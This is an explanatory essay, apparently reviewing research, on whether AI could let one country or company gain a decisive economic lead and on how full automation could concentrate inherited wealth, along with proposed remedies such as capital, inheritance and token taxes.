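Many of the growing leads are also small. In runs where the lead was growing but hadn't reached 100-fold, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. A new technology or a change of policy could easily end such a lead before it became large. A lead can grow forever under the model's equations, but Sytsma notes that it would eventually stop growing, perhaps at a very high level, if followers copied faster when they had more to copy.

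Finally, the model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, with each AI worker as productive as 1 to 16 people. Appendix B of Sytsma's report relaxes this assumption. If a is the amount of AI labour per person, measured in human workers, then a 1% increase in it raises effective labour by s%, where

s = a^ε / (1 + a^ε) and ε = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here σ measures how easily AI can replace people. When AI does 100 times as much work as people, s is 0.99 if replacement is perfect (ε = 1) and 0.91 if σ is 2 (ε = 0.5). Sytsma concludes that imperfect replacement would change the timing and size of a decisive advantage but would not rule it out.

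That conclusion is reasonable if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, human labour and AI are complements, and the result reverses. With σ at 0.5, s falls to 0.01, so extra AI adds almost nothing once human labour is the bottleneck. The leader could still pull ahead through better technology, but no longer by using more AI.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson reaches a similar worry by a simpler route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if AI could do all human work, an economy could turn its output into more workers, and larger economies might grow faster. In Davidson's illustration, growth is proportional to size:

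Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t).

Suppose one country is twice as large as another, and the larger starts out growing at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%. The larger country is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. In year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so real limits would have to slow its growth before then.

Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to win this way. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

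Such a country would also lose a lot by cutting itself off, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that if economies were doubling every year or faster, a temporary fall in output might seem worth accepting in exchange for permanent dominance.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services to places that already have factories and workers. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German plants, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if a bloc of democracies wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

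Countries might also hesitate to form a bloc because of the precedent it would set. If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that within one country the government could stop anyone from breaking away.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that collected even a small part of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly all of the resources in space or only about 60%. If it could take only about 60%, claiming them would preserve an existing lead but not create one.

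Even a country far richer than its rivals might not be able to control them. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. The United States can't dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. A country far enough ahead might eventually find a way to disable those weapons, but it would need a specific military breakthrough as well as a high income.

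### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Sytsma and Davidson both measure leads by size, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starts with how many years ahead the leader is. He argues that during the industrial era, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.

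A project could get that far ahead without producing more ideas than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use public ideas and keeps some of its own secret. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it discovers new ones slightly faster and its lead grows.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A project can get more ideas ahead of its rival without getting further ahead in time. Suppose a project is 90 ideas ahead and its rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If faster public research lets the rival gain 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months.

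If every project kept all its discoveries secret, a three-year lead would stay at three years. But if most progress were public, the leader would have to accumulate secrets ten times as fast to keep its lead from shrinking. Kokotajlo now thinks this makes a decisive lead much harder to get when many projects share in the progress, though a single company that did 30% of the important research might still get one.

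The same distinction matters for Sytsma's 100-fold gap. A follower that grew at 10% a year would take 48 years to reach the leader's present income, but one that doubled its income every year would take less than seven. Its people could soon be very rich by today's standards, but they would still be at a severe disadvantage in a war or in bidding for anything scarce.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how quickly followers could copy the leader in such a world. Kokotajlo argues that engineers would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, by which time the leader would have replaced it. Davidson replies that if AI speeds up invention, it should speed up copying too. Much of their disagreement arose because Kokotajlo was imagining followers without comparable AI, while Davidson assumed they had it. The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best public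 ones, which favours Davidson's assumption. Kokotajlo's would become more realistic if internal models pulled much further ahead.

### What carries over to companies and families

Sytsma's two economies could be single countries or groups of allies, but companies differ from both. In the model, the follower pays for hardware out of its own income. An AI company that has fallen behind can also raise money from investors who expect it to catch up, which weakens the hardware loop. It can hire the leader's staff or train its models on the output of the leader's models, so technology gaps probably close faster between companies than between countries.

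Some evidence supports this. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied rankings in which people compare the answers of different AI models, and data on which models customers use. Developers improved more in the categories where they were behind, though each kept some strengths of its own. The group near the top became more crowded, and customers spread their use across more developers. This suggests a negative λx between companies, but such rankings may reveal little about models that companies keep internal or about how well models do research.

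A company has one advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival. Davidson therefore considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's factories, machines and other productive capital, which are worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of equipment and kept its monopoly for another nine months, its equipment would have to double every month to reach that share. Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year once AI could do all human work. After the online discussion, Davidson would still bet against faster doubling, but thought it more plausible because the company's AI might by then be much better.

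Families are further from Sytsma's model. A household that rents AI can switch models freely, so it has no lasting lead in technology, and the developer gets most of the benefit of learning from its use. Without a technology gap, and with hardware in short supply, only one loop remains:

dh/dt = (μ + λh)·h.

The gap grows only if richer users reinvest faster than their advantage wears away. That never happens in Sytsma's ranges, because μ is at most 0.1 and a hardware gap closes by at least 10% a year. But those figures describe national spending on chips and data centres. A rich family might reinvest most of its income, and its advantage would wear away only as fast as spending, taxes and division among heirs reduced its fortune. It could also buy shares in the leading AI companies to profit from their technological lead.

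## Who owns the machines: inherited wealth after full automation

Anyone with savings can buy shares in AI companies, but most people have little to invest. If machines did all the work, their owners would receive nearly all the income, even if everyone could use excellent AI. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines took over the work, or to their heirs.

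The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow until a war or some other shock interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

### Why capital has needed workers

*Capital* means everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a factory. As long as workers are needed to use capital, its return falls as owners accumulate more of it. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners buy more hammers, each one earns them less. Workers also become scarce relative to tools, so their wages rise.

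The strength of this correction depends on σ, the measure of how easily machines can replace people. Suppose that capital earns a third of all income, and that the amount of capital then doubles while the number of workers stays the same. A standard model of production gives these results:

| | Before | After, if σ is 0.5 | After, if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 120 | 130 |
| Income of capital owners | 33 | 24 | 54 |
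| Income of workers | 67 | 96 | 76 |
| Capital's share | 33% | 20% | 41% |

Workers gain in both cases. When σ is 0.5, the owners' income falls even though their capital has doubled, but when σ is 2, their income rises by 61%.

Piketty's argument holds only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1. Most evidence suggests it is lower, including a review of 2,419 estimates that Trammell and Patel cite. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also stayed between 20% and 40%, even as they have accumulated an enormous amount of capital.

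Full automation would end the correction. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a world where capital is abundant and machines can make every product or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production wouldn't need them. Since robots could build and operate more robots, an extra robot would stay useful however many there were, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

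### Who would start ahead

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The poorer half of American households hold under 3% of the country's household wealth and the richest 0.1% hold 15%, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026).

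Rich and poor Americans hold different mixes of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots. Company shares would probably gain much more from automation. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

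Some of the fastest-growing companies don't sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. A large investor can pay experts to examine a start-up, while a small one has to guess and so offers less for the shares. In a very unequal world, companies would have even less reason to go public, because small investors would have so little money to offer.

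AI could also help small investors by assessing companies cheaply or pooling many people's savings. Some public companies own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, so ordinary shareholders get some of the gains.

New companies have also helped break up old wealth, because their founders often start without a fortune. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI systems can do the founder's job, since the profits would then go to whoever owned those systems.

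### Two fortunes over a century

If a family's only income is the return on its capital, its fortune grows at the rate

growth = s × r,

where r is the return and s is the share of it that the family saves. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn the same return, but one saves 80% of its income and the other 90%.

| Return on capital | Growth if the family saves 80% | Growth if it saves 90% | Ratio of fortunes after 100 years |
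|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4.5% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 8% | 9% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 16% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 33 |

The same small difference in thrift matters much more when returns are high, as they might be if machines could build more machines. A difference in returns would widen the gap further. If both families earned 10%, the thriftier one would end up 2.5 times as rich as the other, but if it earned 11%, it would end up 5.7 times as rich.

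At a 10% return, even the less thrifty family's $100,000 would grow to about $220 million over the century. But a family that started with nothing would still have nothing, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. They can save from their wages today, but after full automation they might have no way to start saving.

Who ends up with the wealth also depends on how much risk each owner takes. Suppose someone can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on an event with a 60% chance of happening. They will eventually go broke if they stake everything each time, and their wealth will grow very slowly if they stake almost nothing. Under a formula called the Kelly rule, staking 20% of their wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth. Trammell and Patel argue that owners who invest roughly this way will eventually hold nearly all the wealth, provided they also save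 as much as anyone else and have access to equally good investments.

### The end of catch-up growth

For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and methods made their many workers more productive. This catch-up would stop if machines replaced the workers. A company might still build a robot factory in Malawi and raise the country's output, but the income would go to the factory's owners abroad. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

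A thrifty country could still gain on the others, but slowly. If its capital grew at 9% a year and a richer country's at 8%, it would need 250 years to close a tenfold gap.

Oil or minerals would help a few countries, such as the Gulf states where American companies are building data centres. But natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

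### How far labour's share would fall

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100%. It could do so if machines replaced people perfectly in every task. Otherwise, capital would have to keep accumulating forever, and people will keep adding to it only while the returns are high enough.

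Rapid progress makes this harder because it quickly makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, the hardware has to earn 33% a year, however much of it already exists. If a scarcity of land, energy or anything else pushed earnings below that level, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

This is a good reason to doubt the extreme result, but it offers workers limited comfort. If capital's share of income stopped at 80% and people owned capital as unequally as they now own public shares, the richest 1% would get 43% of all income through their capital alone. If land became the bottleneck, most of the gains would go to landowners.

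The technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to keep finding paid work. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% do now, and that many of today's jobs were once unimaginable. He also expects people to want some things, such as art, conversation and podcasts, because a person made them.

If Thompson is right, then as machine-made goods became cheap, people would spend more and more of their income on things that only people could provide. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share could then rise, but they assume that most people would find the machine-made version close enough. Nobody yet has good evidence on how people would choose. A preference for human work also might not create many jobs. One podcaster can entertain millions of listeners, so the income might go to a small number of stars.

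### Whether the owners would keep their property

Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything while people still control it under the property laws of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz develops this objection, agreeing that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but arguing that several unstated premises are implausible. Their argument requires people to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it, even though AI systems are far more capable. It also requires governments to respect private property indefinitely, however large the fortunes become.

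Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what would follow if Piketty's model applied, so the objection limits how much their essay can predict but doesn't refute its logic. By the same logic, if the highest savers end up with nearly everything and the law lets AI systems own property, a system that invested well and spent nothing on itself would eventually become richer than every human family.

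Mowshowitz expects that voters would tax or confiscate extreme wealth if they kept democratic control. Wealth could therefore keep concentrating indefinitely only if the state were strong enough to protect fortunes of any size but unable or unwilling to tax them. The rich would have a strong incentive to seek such a state and a great deal of money to spend on getting it.

Trammell and Patel think ordinary people might keep some political power even if nobody needed their work, because they could still do a lot of damage. Mowshowitz sides with the researcher Jan Kulveit, who replies that this power would fade too, because AI could help governments detect unrest early and biological weapons threaten people much more than machines.

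Thompson and Mowshowitz both question whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich. Mowshowitz would happily accept being a thousand times richer and no longer ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. Mowshowitz thinks the better reason for concern is that great wealth tends to become political power.

### Florentine families after six centuries

If fortunes naturally grew apart, descendants of rich medieval families should be vastly richer than other people today. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) tested how much of an old advantage survives. They matched surnames from a 1427 survey of Florentine households' property and occupations with the city's 2011 tax records. The matched data covered about 800 surnames and 52,000 taxpayers.

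"Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run: Florence 1427–2011" compares taxpayers in Florence whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile in 1427 with those whose ancestors were at the 10th. In 2011, the first group earned about 5% more and had about 12% more real estate wealth. A taxpayer whose ancestors earned ten times as much as another's would be expected to earn only about 10% more.

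Even this is more persistence than studies of parents and children would suggest. In modern Florence, parents who earn 10% more than others have children who earn about 4.6% more on average, so about 46% of the gap persists. If that had been true since 1427, nothing measurable would remain after some 20 generations. For 4% to remain, as Barone and Mocetti found, about 85% of the gap would have had to persist in each generation, because 0.85^20 is about 0.04. They suggest that mobility was much lower before industrialisation, and their fifteenth-century data support this.

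A shared surname doesn't prove descent, and errors in matching probably make the link look weaker than it was. But more than half of the 1427 surnames had no match in 2011, and if those families' descendants had kept none of their ancestors' advantage, the earnings figure would fall from 4% to 1.6%. On either estimate, almost all of the original gap has closed, so old fortunes in Florence didn't compound for long.

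### Slaveholders' sons and grandsons

A second study followed families who suddenly lost a fortune. Before the American Civil War, white Southerners counted the people they enslaved as property, and these claims made up about half of the region's recorded wealth. Emancipation ended the claims without compensation almost everywhere in the South. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) used census records to compare white households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different shares of that wealth in enslaved people.

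By 1870, the households that had enslaved more people were substantially poorer than other Southern households. Their sons had almost entirely caught up with other Southerners by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940, but this doesn't mean that the families regained everything they had lost. In a 2019 working paper, the same researchers also compared wealthy Southerners with equally wealthy Northerners, and found that about a quarter of the fathers' losses passed to the sons and a tenth to the grandsons.

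Inherited money does not easily explain the sons' recovery. Most Southern landowners kept their land, but so did the families in the comparison group. Ager and colleagues think marriage and connections to other elite families may have helped, and they found less evidence that business skill did. In the working paper, sons tended to marry into former slaveholding families that had lost less than their own.

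The two studies suggest that social position can outlast a fortune, at least for a few generations. Under full automation, connections and education might no longer lead to well-paid work, and a family that lost its capital would then have no way to earn it back. A single large redistribution might therefore change families' relative wealth for much longer than emancipation did among white Southern families.

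### What breaks up fortunes, and how AI could stop it

Spending, taxes, division among heirs, bad investments, wars and revolutions all break up fortunes. People without inherited wealth also earn wages and start companies, which reduces the old families' share of total wealth.

Death limits the concentration of wealth because estates are taxed and divided among heirs. A fortune that grows at 5% a year multiplies 4.3-fold in 30 years. If the state then takes 40% and three children share the rest, each gets 14% less than their parent started with. After three such generations, each heir has about two thirds of the original sum. An owner who lived through the same 90 years and kept the fortune whole would have 81 times the original sum.

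AI could make this happen by helping to end ageing. But if returns were high enough, death would do little to limit fortunes anyway. At 20% growth, each of the three children would inherit 47 times what their parent began with, even after the tax.

AI could also keep heirs from spending their inheritance. Families already use trusts for this, and an AI trustee might follow the founder's instructions more faithfully than a human one. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI as capable as people could stop ageing, death, foreign intervention and changes in society from destabilising institutions, as they have in the past. Such AI, it argues, could preserve a detailed description of someone's goals and run an institution that competently pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

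Finnveden and colleagues claim that such lock-in would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. An institution would also need enough power to defend itself, which a family trust lacks because it depends on courts and laws that other people can change. One or two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the *fee tail*, a legal device that kept land within a family. An AI trustee that followed its founder's instructions too rigidly might also invest badly as the world changed, but a founder who gave it more freedom would have less control over it.

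People who lived for centuries might not keep the same aims either. They could grow bored with saving, quarrel with their relatives or give the money away. However, if even a few owners never stopped saving, wealth would become concentrated again.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep global tax on large fortunes. A fairly low rate might be enough to stop a gap from growing. In the earlier example, where two fortunes grow at 16% and 18% a year, an annual tax of 1.7% on the faster-growing one would keep them level. Reducing an existing gap would require a higher rate.

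Albrecht objects that workers could end up paying a tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax, and the government takes half of all income from capital. Investments must then earn 10% before tax, so people stop making those that earn less. In the simplest textbook model, where capital gets a third of income and never wears out, the amount of capital eventually falls by 65% and wages by 29%. Workers would be about 12% worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue from the tax.

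That is a strong argument against taxing capital heavily while most people live on wages. It is much weaker after full automation, because people without capital would have no wages to lose. Albrecht is right that the tax would still slow growth, and Trammell and Patel expect it to do so more than a capital tax does today. But if growth had already made the economy enormous, even a small tax could support everyone.

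Enforcement may be the bigger problem, because owners can move their investments to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor then puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade at 5% returns, or in less than a year at 100% returns. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's factories, because they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby.

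Large countries can pressure tax havens today because most havens have small economies. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. After full automation, a haven that attracted enough factories might become too powerful to threaten.

Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they can spend themselves, so a tax at death should reduce saving by less than a yearly tax would. Mowshowitz replies that if AI ends ageing, there may be few inheritances to tax.

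### Taxing the use of AI

A government could avoid discouraging investment by taxing consumption. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a *token tax*, a surcharge on purchases of text and other output from AI models. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a business that used AI to make another product wouldn't pay it.

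The customer's own government would collect the money, wherever the model ran. Countries without AI companies could therefore share in the proceeds, which would partly compensate them for losing catch-up growth.

But the revenue might be disappointing. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, if AI became 13 times cheaper, people would have to use 13 times as much to keep revenue the same. Companies could also underreport their tokens, since outsiders can't yet count them reliably. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the numbers, but that wouldn't work for customers who ran open-weight models on their own computers. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together to make retaliation harder.

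A token tax would also leave ownership unchanged. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat tax on all consumption, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would discourage neither saving nor investment. But a family that saved nearly everything would pay little tax while it kept saving, and its share of the world's capital could keep growing. Taxes on consumption are therefore better at giving everyone an income than at preventing a few people from owning most of the economy.

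### Giving more people a share

Governments could instead help more people become owners. Trammell and Patel suggest that they let banks invest deposits more freely, make it easier for companies to go public, and subsidise small inheritances, perhaps with a payment for every baby. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) takes a different approach, proposing that writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain together for payment from AI companies.

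A payment at birth would be cheap if the program started early. Giving $10,000 in shares to each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost about $36 billion annually. If the shares grew at 8% a year, each account would hold about $470,000 after 50 years. A one-off grant need not reduce the return on new investment, although the taxes that paid for it might.

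Some people would sell their shares early and have nothing left when wages disappeared. Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast people could spend these assets, which would protect them and their children but also stop them from using the money in an emergency. A national fund that nobody could sell would avoid the problem. Norway has one, which owns about 1.5% of the world's publicly traded shares. But the people running a fund large enough to support a whole population would control much of the economy, so citizens would need a reliable way to remove those people.
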